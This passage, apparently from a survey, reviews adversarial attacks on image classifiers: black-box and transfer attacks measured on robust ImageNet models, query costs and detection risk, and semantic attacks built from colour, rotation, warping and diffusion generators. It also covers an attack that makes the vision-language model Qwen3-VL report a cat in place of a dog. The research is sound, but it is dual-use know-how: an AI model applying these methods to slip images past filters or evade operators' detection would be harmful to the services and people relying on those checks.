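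One experiment compared two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and the other adversarially trained. On the undefended network, the hybrid attacks TREMBA and BASES succeeded on 89.56% and 81.08% of images. LGV, a transfer attack that retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate and collects many versions of it along the way, succeeded on 90.11%. None of the three succeeded on more than 4% of images against the adversarially trained network.

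The next experiment tested nine robust models from RobustBench. The results for four of them are below, given as the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded. The two ResNets had standard adversarial training, while the larger ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L also had extensive pre-training and data augmentation.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.53 | 43.84 | 25.95 | 25.98 |
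| Square Attack | 20.58 | 16.05 | 8.56 | 8.65 |
| SignFlip | 4.60 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| TREMBA | 4.06 | 3.56 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| LGV | 2.27 | 2.92 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| BASES | 2.36 | 2.83 | 1.16 | 1.26 |

Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful when it changes the predicted label, so these success rates don't equal 100 minus robust accuracy. For Swin-L, with a robust accuracy of 59.56%, that subtraction gives about 40%, but AutoAttack's success rate is about 26%. An image that the model mislabelled before the attack lowers robust accuracy, but it counts as a success only if the attack changes its label.

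Square Attack, the strongest black-box attack in the table, succeeds a little over a third as often as AutoAttack on ResNet-50 and exactly a third as often on Swin-L. Models with informative gradients should show roughly this gap. If the gradients were masked, the two rates would be closer, because Square Attack would account for most of AutoAttack's successes. But part of the gap comes from the query limit. Djilani and colleagues allowed Square Attack 1,000 queries and one start per image, while its designers allowed 10,000 queries in their ImageNet experiments.

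More computation helped the hybrid attacks little at this perturbation budget. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES and TREMBA four times as much, the attacks still succeeded on only 2.56% and 5.24% of images against the robust ResNet-50. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 helped TREMBA much more, increasing its success rate on this network to 32.67%, and to about 38% with twice as many queries. BASES reached only about 14% even with the extra queries. Against the undefended ResNet-50, both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images at 16/255.

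The corresponding gap for Square Attack is uncertain because *RobustBlack* gives a 79% success rate in one place as the result for the undefended network at 4/255, and in another as the result of a run at 16/255 with twice the queries.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. This looks right across the whole table, since models that resist AutoAttack better also tend to resist the black-box attacks better. The proxy is less useful for comparing the leading models. Going from ConvNeXt-B to the larger ConvNeXt-L lowers AutoAttack's success rate from 28.01% to 25.95%, but Square Attack's rate barely changes, from 8.90% to 8.56%. SignFlip succeeds slightly more often against Swin-L than against the smaller Swin-B. All nine models also met RobustBench's entry rules, which exclude many defences with unreliable gradients, so the experiment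 can't show whether the proxy works for such defences.

### A second-ranked model that transfers expose

One of the nine models, MixedNUTS, doesn't fit the pattern. It is an ensemble that combines the outputs of a robust Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXt to keep the robustness of the first and the accuracy of the second. Its robust accuracy of 58.50% is the second highest of the nine, and AutoAttack's success rate on it, 25.48%, is the lowest.

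The ensemble does much worse against attacks that use surrogates. BASES succeeds on 4.77% of images against the ensemble, compared with 1.26% against Swin-L and 2.36% against the robust ResNet-18, which has the lowest robust accuracy of the nine models. Nine of the twelve surrogate-based attacks succeed more often against the ensemble than against ResNet-18.

Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary half of the ensemble is the cause. The attacker's surrogates are also ordinary networks, so perturbations that fool them are likely to fool that half, and its wrong answer can then make the combined output wrong.

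Their later experiments with robust surrogates support this. When the attacker runs the momentum attack on an ordinary WideResNet-101 surrogate, it succeeds on 2.00% of images against the ensemble and 0.51% against Swin-L. With a robust surrogate of the same architecture, it succeeds on 7.59% against the ensemble and 8.94% against Swin-L, which reverses the order. The same reversal occurs for eight of the eleven attacks in that experiment. Whether the ensemble is more robust than Swin-L thus depends on the attacker's surrogate, and a single white-box score can't show that.

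The weakness is small in absolute terms, since the difference between 4.77% and 1.26% is about 175 images in 5,000. An attacker with full access would still succeed on about five times as many images as BASES does. A user who cares only about the worst case therefore has no reason to rank the ensemble lower because of this weakness.

### Robust models as surrogates

Anyone can download RobustBench's models, including attackers. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES with two robust surrogates, a WideResNet-101 and a Swin-B, in place of its ten ordinary ones. The figures are success rates at 4/255.

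| Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| MixedNUTS ensemble | 4.77% | 11.77% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Robust surrogates raise the success rate on Swin-L tenfold, to nearly half of AutoAttack's, but reduce it by more than three quarters on the undefended network. Averaged over all eleven attacks and the four robust targets, they raise the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points.

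Attacks transfer when the two models' gradients agree, and this agreement explains both changes. Djilani and colleagues measured it by computing the loss gradients of each pair of models on 1,000 images and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The gradients of robust targets were more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust models had very different architectures and sizes.

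They also offer an explanation. An attack on an ordinary surrogate can exploit weaknesses that adversarial training mostly removes, so the perturbation fails on a target that has had such training. An attack on a robust surrogate has to find an error that survives adversarial training, and another robust model is more likely to share that error.

LGV is an exception. Using a robust surrogate raises its success rate on Swin-L only from 1.10% to 1.57%. GHOST, which makes random changes to the surrogate's internal connections, improves from 0.53% to 8.16%. Djilani and colleagues checked the surrogates just before the attacks. The GHOST versions still had an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, but the LGV versions had 0% because LGV's extra training had destroyed their robustness. LGV was in effect attacking from ordinary surrogates again, so it still succeeded on 81.34% of images against the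 undefended network.

The Swin-L result somewhat favours the attacker, because the surrogate, Swin-B, is a smaller model with the same type of architecture and the same training method. But BASES gains almost as much on ResNet-18, which shares neither with Swin-B. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the designers of the top 20 defences on the ImageNet leaderboard had examined how a defence might help black-box attackers.

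### Which attacks transfer best

A defence's apparent strength depends heavily on which transfer attack the tester chooses. Wang and colleagues included five defended models in their 2026 benchmark, where the attacker computes perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing make the classifier itself more stable. Randomised smoothing does this by classifying many noisy copies of the image and taking a vote. The other three defences try to clean the image first. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove adversarial perturbations, while DiffPure adds noise, then removes it with an image generator. The table shows the percentage of images that each defended model misclassified.

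| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small steps | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| With momentum | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| Momentum and neighbourhood averaging | 41.9 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| GRA | 49.7 | 43.1 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 41.3 |

HGD looks like the best of the five defences under the simplest attack, but it ranks fourth under GRA (gradient relevance attack), a more elaborate gradient method. A tester who used only the simplest attack would have reached the wrong conclusion about HGD.

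The high starting figure for adversarial training makes it look weaker than it is, because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the model would get wrong without any attack, and adversarially trained models make more such errors. The increase from the first row to the last is more informative. It is 10 percentage points for adversarial training, 17 for randomised smoothing, about 33 for NRP and DiffPure, and 68 for HGD. Adversarial training therefore degrades least as the attack improves, even at four times RobustBench's budget. A robust surrogate would probably narrow its lead, given what Djilani and colleagues found.

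*BlackboxBench*, the collection of 59 attacks by Zheng and colleagues, reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best attacks on each kind of access were the following:

| Access | Best attack | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | CISA | Uses a surrogate to guide the gradient estimate |
| Scores | MCG | Combines a surrogate with query feedback |
| No queries, untargeted | SIA | Applies many different transformations to one image |
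| No queries, targeted | Bayesian Attack | Fine-tunes the surrogate and samples many versions of it |

Whether the attacker sees only labels or also scores, the best-performing attack also uses a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues also combined 15 transfer attacks in pairs and tested 98 combinations, using a ResNet-50 surrogate. Pairs that included SIA succeeded on 75.1% of images on average. The best pair succeeded on 78.5% and combined SIA with an ensemble that averages its members' class scores.

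These figures are averages over all the target models, so they can hide large differences between targets. The ImageNet transfer tests cover 14 ordinary targets and three adversarially trained ones. An attack that always fooled the ordinary targets and never fooled the adversarially trained ones would still average 82%. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, which is consistent with the results for robust surrogates.

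Query attacks also reveal differences between models that a white-box benchmark can't. Ordinary ImageNet models score close to 0% under AutoAttack, so they look equally weak on the leaderboard. But Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resist query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. Images far from the boundary also take more queries to fool, whichever attack is used.

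### What an attack costs

A robust accuracy of 60% doesn't distinguish between an attacker who needs 20 queries for each success and one who needs 20,000. Papers on query attacks usually report the average or median number of queries. Suya and colleagues give an example of how much surrogate models can reduce this number. They allowed each attacker four surrogates and the target's full scores. Square Attack, which ignores the surrogates, succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries. ODS-RGF, a newer attack that uses the surrogates to choose its search directions, averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Suya and colleagues then tried a hybrid that runs a transfer attack first and uses Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack fails. It also succeeded on every image, with an average of 117 queries.

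Easy images lower such averages. Square Attack begins with random stripes, which fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on about 35% of images at the first query, before the attacker had learned anything from the model.

Counting every model call can also mislead, because it treats calls to an attack's own surrogates the same as queries to the target. In the default settings that Djilani and colleagues list, BASES makes about 2,000 calls per image, nearly all to its surrogates (20 rounds of ten PGD steps on ten models), while TREMBA sends about 4,000 queries per image to the target. Yet with two robust surrogates, BASES succeeds on 12.55% of images against Swin-L, more than the 8.65% that Square Attack reaches with up to 1,000 queries.

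#### Computing time

Transfer attacks make no queries, so the main resource they use is computation. Researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because some attacks take far longer per step and a real attacker would run an attack for as long as it kept improving.

One study tested targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, giving each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. One attack, which combines momentum with random resizing, had succeeded on less than 20% of images after the usual 40 steps. With more steps it succeeded on nearly 80%, and it still finished before a more elaborate attack could complete 40 steps. It had seemed slightly worse than an attack that averages gradients over different regions of the image, but it ran nearly twice as fast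 and did better when both had the same amount of time.

However, the attacker doesn't know when to stop. In these experiments, the surrogates misclassified every image almost at once, but success on the target kept rising for much longer, so stopping when the surrogates failed would lose most of the attack's potential. Running for as long as possible can also reduce success. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined. The loss on the surrogates kept rising, so the attacker could not detect the peak from local measurements.

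Which attack works better can depend on whether the attacker is limited by queries or by time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on an ordinary Inception-v3. One uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new query using a statistical model of all earlier answers. The other, RayS, uses a simple search along straight lines. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often with the same small number of queries, but its calculations are slow, and RayS succeeded far more often in the same time. When the attacker could see all the scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian method on both measures.

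#### The risk of detection

Each query may cost money, and Suya and colleagues point out that it also carries a risk of detection. Plain query counts treat all queries alike, but an operator may look more closely at some. If an attacker uses Square Attack to get a picture past a filter, the attack starts from the blocked picture and stops at its first success, so the filter blocks every query except the last. A run of 1,000 queries could leave 999 nearly identical blocked pictures in the operator's records.

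With HopSkipJump, about half of the small trial changes land on the blocked side of the boundary, so a run of 25,000 queries would produce roughly 12,000 blocked pictures. A transfer attack sends a single picture, so a failed attempt reveals very little. An operator who can recognise repeated, similar uploads is therefore much better protected against query attacks than against transfer attacks, but robust accuracy does not measure this difference.

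### Testing a system with hidden parameters

Outside testers of a commercial service often have no access to its gradients, so they can run only black-box attacks. The share of images that survive any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be very loose. If Swin-L were a closed service, a tester using Square Attack with 1,000 queries would see 8.65% of labels change, and one using LGV with ordinary surrogates would see about 1% change. The owner, running AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget as both testers, would see 26% change.

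Testers who don't know whether a service has had adversarial training should try both ordinary and robust surrogates, because BASES lost most of its successes on both the undefended network and Swin-L when it used the wrong kind.

Surrogates may also be less useful against a real service than in the benchmarks, where surrogates and targets have usually learned the same classes from the same ImageNet photographs. A company's training data may be secret and quite different, and Suya and colleagues note that attacks can succeed much less often when the surrogate's data no longer overlaps with the target's.

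Djilani and colleagues describe several defences designed specifically to stop query attacks. These can mislead an outside tester just as masked gradients mislead a white-box one. One adds random noise to each query, which disrupts estimates of the gradient. Another, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, slightly alters the scores the model returns, so that an attacker who follows them moves in the wrong direction while the predicted labels stay accurate. A failed query attack against either defence would not show that the adversarial examples are gone. A transfer attack doesn't depend on the altered scores, and an evaluator with full access can attack the underlying model directly.

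Ordinary image processing can unintentionally have a similar effect. Many services resize, crop or compress an uploaded picture before classifying it, which removes some of an attacker's changes. Djilani and colleagues cite work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, who found that query attacks became about seven times less effective when the attacker ignored this step. Attacks designed for this processing easily overcame the problem. A low success rate from a standard attack may therefore mean only that the tester hasn't worked out what the service does to its images. A white-box test of the classifier alone omits these steps, whereas queries to the live service test the whole system that an attacker would face.

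## How are changes of colour, geometry and content turned into attacks?

Under a norm limit, the attacker picks a separate change for every pixel value. In a semantic attack, they pick the settings of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, and the transformation determines what happens to each pixel. If A is the transformation and δ now stands for its settings, the attacker looks for

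the maximum over δ in Δ of J(A(x; δ), y),

where J is again the model's loss. The allowed set Δ is a range of angles or hue shifts, so the pixel changes can be as large as the transformation makes them.

### One setting for the whole image

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks from five common image edits. Two of the edits use the HSV colour system, which describes a colour by its hue (an angle on a colour wheel), saturation and brightness value. In the table, h, s and x are the original hue, saturation and pixel value, and (u, v) is a pixel's position measured from the image's centre.

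| Change | Result | Allowed δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | h + δ, clipped to 0 to 2π | −π to π |
| Saturation | s · δ, clipped to 0 to 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | x + δ, clipped to 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | x · δ, clipped to 0 to 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | (u cos δ + v sin δ, −u sin δ + v cos δ) | −10° to 10° |

These intervals are wide. The brightness limit is twice the 0.1 shift that was already far outside the usual ImageNet budget, and the hue interval can turn a red bus cyan. Papers also use different intervals, so accuracy under a contrast attack means little unless the interval is given. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same contrast formula but lets the factor lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and any factor of zero or less turns the whole picture black.

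To find the worst setting, Hsiung and colleagues use component-wise PGD, which applies the PGD update to the setting instead of the pixels:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂J/∂δ)).

With ten steps, the step size α is an eighth of the interval's width (2.5° for rotation and 0.05 for brightness), so the attack can cross the whole interval.

Changing a single setting, such as brightness, gives the attacker much less control than changing each pixel separately. A brightness shift of δ adds δ to every pixel value, so the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is the sum of the pixel gradients gᵢ. Positive and negative gradients cancel in that sum, so a brightness shift usually raises the loss far less than an l-infinity attack with the same budget. A semantic attack therefore tends to need much larger pixel changes to have the same effect.

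### Chaining changes, and why the order matters

A photograph can be both tilted and badly lit, so Hsiung and colleagues also apply several changes one after another. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that labels 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. A hue attack alone lowered its accuracy to 50.9%. Adding saturation and rotation lowered it to 33.4%, and combining all five changes lowered it to 21.1%.

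The order in which the changes are applied affects the result. Take a pixel value of 0.5, a contrast factor of 1.3 and a brightness shift of 0.2. Applying contrast first gives 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85, while applying brightness first gives (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91. Clipping can also destroy information. If a brightness shift pushes a pale sky to pure white, no later step can recover the detail in its clouds.

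Five changes have 120 possible orders, and six have 720. An order has no gradient to follow, so Hsiung and colleagues replace it with a table of weights that does:

1. Give every change a weight for every position in the chain, so that each row and column of the table sums to 1.
2. Build a blended image. At each position, apply every change separately to the current image and average the results by that position's weights.
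3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the blended image with respect to the weights, and use it to increase the weights that raise the loss.
4. Rescale the rows and columns in turn, 20 times, to bring their sums back to 1.
5. Read off a single order from the table, then run component-wise PGD on each change in that order.

The attack repeats this up to five times per image. Ordinary ResNet-50 networks had 59.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on ImageNet against the five changes in random order. With the learned order, accuracy was 44.2% on CIFAR-10 and 20.6% on ImageNet.

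Chains can also include a norm-bounded attack. On one adversarially trained ImageNet network, a contrast change followed by l-infinity noise succeeded on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, but the reverse order succeeded on only 48.8%. One likely reason is that noise computed after the contrast change can be fitted to the altered image, whereas noise computed first can be weakened by the contrast change that follows.

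Hsiung and colleagues optimise the settings one after another. Updating them all at once made the attack weaker. On the CIFAR-10 network, the simultaneous version had a success rate of 30.9% with learned orders, compared with about 54% for the sequential version (calculated from the accuracies of 95.2% before the attack and 44.2% after it). Both versions search the same set of settings, so the difference comes from how well each one searches.

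### Rotation and translation: grid search beats the gradient

With only two or three settings, an attacker can simply try them all. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied rotations of up to 30° combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width. That is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels on their ImageNet pictures. Black pixels fill the gaps at the edges. They compared three ways of searching:

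- **Gradient search** runs PGD on the angle and the two shifts for 200 steps. Each step is 1% of the allowed range, or 0.6° for the angle.
- **Grid search** tries 31 angles, 2° apart, with five shifts in each direction, which makes 775 combinations.
- **Worst-of-k** draws k random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

Grid search was much stronger than gradient search. It lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. It takes 775 forward passes through the network. Gradient search takes 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so it needs about half as much computation if the two kinds of pass take equally long. Grid search also needs only the predicted label, so an attacker with 775 queries could run it against a closed service.

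The shape of the loss explains this result. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift, they found many separate peaks. Gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. Pixel attacks rarely have this problem, and runs from different starting points tend to reach about the same loss. An attack that can adjust over 100,000 pixel values can nearly always find a change that still raises the loss, while one with only three settings soon reaches a point where no small change does.

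A grid can miss a narrow peak between two of its points, so its result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A later study, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), refined the grid to 7,500 combinations to check how loose this bound is. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the coarser grid had already found most of the errors.

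Gradient search also beats grid search on longer chains. Hsiung and colleagues found that component-wise PGD did better on a fixed chain of all five changes, using five random starts and ten steps per change, or 250 steps in all. A grid with ten values for each change would have 100,000 combinations. The random starts also give the gradient search several chances to begin near a high peak in the loss.

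#### Why a random rotation is not an attack

Corruption tests, such as the artificial fog that Croce and colleagues used to test CIFAR-10 models, apply changes chosen without using the model's response. They measure average accuracy over typical changes, whereas an attack searches for the worst change for each image. If 5% of the allowed rotations fool a model on a certain picture, one random rotation fools it 5% of the time, the worst of ten fools it about 40% of the time, and an exhaustive search always succeeds. Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by up to 30%, which matters for ordinary use because real photographs are rarely level and centred. The worst-case rotations and shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost zero.

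### Moving every pixel separately

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) describe stAdv, an attack that gives each pixel its own small horizontal and vertical displacement, so a 224 by 224 picture has 100,352 settings. They point out that moving a picture by one pixel can cause a large l-2 change that a person doesn't notice. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel across the stripes changes every value by the full range.

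For each pixel of the new image, stAdv stores a displacement (Δu, Δv) to the point in the original image that supplies its colour. That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones, giving closer ones more weight. If the point lies a quarter of the way from one pixel to its right-hand neighbour, the new colour is 75% of the first and 25% of the second. This average changes smoothly with the displacement, so the attacker can compute gradients through it.

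The attack then minimises

L_adv + 0.05 · L_flow.

L_adv is the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the class the attacker wants, and it reaches zero once the wanted class is in front. L_flow adds up, over all neighbouring pixels p and q, how differently the two move:

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²).

The stAdv attack penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move, so it bends the picture smoothly instead of scattering its pixels. Shifting the whole picture sideways therefore adds no penalty. Because each new colour is an average of nearby original colours, stAdv can't add noise to an area of uniform colour.

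With full access to the models, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of images for three MNIST networks, and on 99.56% and 98.84% for two CIFAR-10 networks. These figures are hard to compare with robust accuracy at a fixed budget, because L_flow penalises bending the image but sets no upper limit on it. The attack can therefore bend a resistant image further until it succeeds. The limit on stAdv is whether people still recognise the picture, which only a test with people can establish.

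### Recolouring with a function

ReColorAdv similarly moves from few settings to many, but for colour. In this attack, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker chooses a function that maps each colour to a new colour and applies it to the whole image. The attack can make one shade of green in a lawn slightly yellower, but it must change every pixel of that shade in the same way, which rules out ordinary pixel noise.

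A shift in hue or brightness applies one setting to all colours. ReColorAdv places a grid of points in the three-dimensional colour space, stores a separate change for each point and interpolates for the colours in between. With ten points along each axis, there would be 3,000 settings. ReColorAdv sets a separate limit on the change in each colour dimension, and a smoothness penalty, much like the one in stAdv, discourages it from moving similar colours in different directions.

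The colour space affects how visible a colour change is. Equal distances in RGB (the red, green and blue values of an image file) don't look equal to people. In an example from Laidlaw and Feizi, an attack in RGB left bright green blotches, while one in CIELUV, a colour space designed to match human perception, looked more natural.

Other colour attacks use different restrictions. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), Hosseini and Poovendran started this line of work by changing hue and saturation. ACE adjusts colours with a simple piecewise-linear filter, while cAdv passes the picture through a colourisation network and alters the hints it gives that network. ColorFool (2019) changes the two colour channels of Lab, another perceptual colour space, and leaves the lightness unchanged. It also identifies what is in the picture and preserves colours where people would notice a change, such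 as on a person.

### Changing content with an image generator

The transformations above keep the scene and change how it looks. An image generator lets the attacker change the contents too, for example by altering the background or the texture of an object. Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little of it at each step. These models usually work on a latent code, a compressed list of numbers that a decoder turns into an image. The attacker searches for a small change to this code that produces an image the classifier mislabels.

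Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, describe one such method, APA. It computes the attack on a surrogate classifier and starts from an existing photograph:

1. **Fit the generator to the photograph.** Encode the picture as a latent code z₀. Add noise to it and train a small set of extra weights (known as LoRA) to help the generator predict that noise. This makes the generator more likely to reproduce the same picture later.
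2. **Invert the generator.** Run the denoising process backwards, so that z₀ becomes a noisy code z_T. Without an attack, denoising z_T gives nearly the original picture again.
3. **Generate and classify.** Denoise z_T, decode the result and compute the surrogate's loss. In the last ten denoising steps, the surrogate's gradient also steers each step towards misclassification.
4. **Move the code.** Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to z_T, averaged over blends of the final picture with the generator's earlier guesses at it. Then add g to a running total, as in the momentum attack on pixels, and move every value of z_T by 0.04 in the direction of the total's sign. Keep every value within 0.4 of where it started.
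5. **Repeat ten times**, then decode the final picture.

Blending in the earlier guesses has the same purpose as input variation in ordinary transfer attacks.

Computing g is the most demanding part, since the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. One version of APA avoids this by using the gradient at the end of the process, multiplied by a constant, in place of the gradient at z_T. The other computes the gradient exactly, but stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when it needs them. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, nine other networks misclassified an average of 75.32% of the pictures from the first version and 88.02% of those from the second. These results aren't strictly comparable, because the first version used 50 denoising steps and the second used ten. Both figures also include pictures that the networks might have misclassified without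 the attack, since the same kinds of network mislabel about 7% of unaltered pictures. Still, *Natural Color Fool*, the strongest colour attack in the comparison, reached only 41.90%.

The limit of 0.4 applies to the latent code and doesn't limit how much the picture changes. Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to the code can severely alter the picture's content, which is why they fit the generator to the photograph first. They also tried changing the text prompt's representation instead of the latent code. The resulting images looked closer to the originals (0.09 instead of 0.23 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference), but the attack's success rate fell to 62.08%.

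#### Starting from a description

An attacker can also start from a text instruction instead of a photograph, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. They warn that optimising through the whole generator may fool the generator itself, so that it draws something that doesn't match the instruction. If a classifier then gives the picture a different label from the one the instruction implies, it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

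Their method alters the code during denoising instead. At each late step, it roughly predicts the finished picture in one to four large jumps, computes the classifier's loss on that prediction, changes the current code to raise the loss, and then takes the normal denoising step. It also limits how far the altered code may drift from the one the generator would have produced without an attack.

#### Using the target's scores alone

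Both of these methods require the attacker to compute the classifier's gradients. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, query the target instead. They invert the last five of 20 denoising steps, then alternate between attacking the latent code and denoising it. In each attack, they make small random changes to the code, decode the results and send the pictures to the target. They use the returned scores to estimate which direction raises the probability of the strongest wrong class, as NES does for pixels, and move the code that way by at most 0.1 per value. They attack the code six times, once before denoising and once after each step, so a limit of Q queries per attack allows at most 6Q queries per picture.

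Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures on eleven ordinary networks. The table shows average accuracy and FID, which measures how much the overall statistics of a set of pictures differ from those of a reference set. Lower FID values mean the statistics are closer. ZOsignSGD, a relative of NES, was the best of the six score-based methods they adapted.

| Attack | Most queries per picture | Accuracy left | FID |
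|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA, exact gradient, other networks as surrogates | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD on the latent code | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| ZOsignSGD on the latent code | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| The same, with guidance towards the runner-up class | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The attack in the last row uses one more query per denoising step to find the highest-scoring wrong class, then uses the generator to move the picture slightly towards that class. This makes the attack stronger but can add visible features of the other class. A gentler variant instead searches for a small change to the prompt's representation, and it barely raises FID. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so a low FID doesn't prove, for any of these attacks, that each picture still shows its original object.

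APA had no access to the target, so the comparison with it mainly shows how much 720 queries help. Comparing the query methods is more informative, and those that change all the latent values together did best. With the same 720 queries, Square Attack, though very efficient on pixels, left 24.1% accuracy, and SimBA, which changes one value at a time, left 70.8%. Chen and colleagues also adapted HopSkipJump, but its attack on a ResNet-50 got weaker with more queries, with accuracy rising from 37.9% after 360 to 45.2% after 7,200. Many of its images were so close to the decision boundary that they returned to the correct class when rounded to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

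### Tiny pixel changes that alter the reported content

Some papers use "semantic" to describe the attacker's goal rather than the change to the picture. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) use an ordinary l-infinity budget to attack Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The model represents an image as a sequence of vectors, each covering a fixed block of the picture. They use full access to the model to adjust the pixels of a photograph of, say, a dog until each vector resembles the vector for the same block of a photograph of a cat.

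At a budget of 4/255, the attack completely replaced the dog with a cat in the model's answers for 38.2% of image pairs. The model named the cat as the main object, answered that a cat was present and answered that there was no dog. At 2/255, it answered that a cat was present in 35.0% of pairs but met all three conditions in only 8.7%. A person looking at the altered image still sees a dog. The attack allows the same set of changes to the image as a standard norm-bounded test, but the attacker optimises a different loss. In a semantic attack, by contrast, a person may notice at once that the colours or the background have changed, and the model's changed answer is wrong because the object is still the same.

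## Does robustness to small pixel changes protect against semantic changes?

Most colour shifts and rotations change the pixels by more than norm-bounded adversarial training allows for. The training might still help if it taught the network to use features that don't depend on colour or angle. Researchers have tested this by running semantic attacks on networks with and without the training. It helps against warping and many added patterns, but it usually makes networks less robust to plain changes of colour, lighting and angle.

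### One change at a time

Hsiung and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, an ordinary one and one with l-infinity adversarial training. Under a hue attack that could use the whole colour wheel, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 50.9% for the ordinary network and from 62.4% to 38.1% for the adversarially trained one. Much of the gap between the networks was there before the attack, so a fairer comparison counts only the pictures that each network originally got right. On those, the attack succeeded 34.3% of the time against the ordinary network and 39.9% against the adversarially trained one.

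The table shows success rates on the images each network initially classified correctly. The gap is smaller by this measure, but the ordinary network still does better. If anything, the measure favors the adversarially trained network, which classifies fewer images correctly, and those are probably the easier ones. The result is the same for the other four changes and for all five on CIFAR-10.

| Change | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
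|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 34.3% | 39.9% | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Saturation | 4.9% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 19.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Brightness | 9.5% | 14.6% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Contrast | 5.9% | 10.8% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Brightness and contrast show the largest relative increases on CIFAR-10. This may be because an l-infinity attack can erase or fake any faint difference between pixels, so adversarial training favours features with strong differences. A contrast factor of 0.7 shrinks every difference by 30%, which would hurt a network that relies on strong differences more than a standard one. Adversarially trained models also did badly in fog, which reduces contrast.

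Lower accuracy may be a second cause, because smaller changes can alter a network's less confident predictions. Hsiung and colleagues also tested a network that was trained with a faster form of adversarial training and correctly labels only 53.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. The hue attack succeeded on 49.3% of its images and the rotation attack on 29.8%, both well above the rates for the other adversarially trained network.

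These comparisons rely on component-wise PGD, which can miss errors that a fine grid search would find and may miss more of them on the ordinary network.

### Several changes at once

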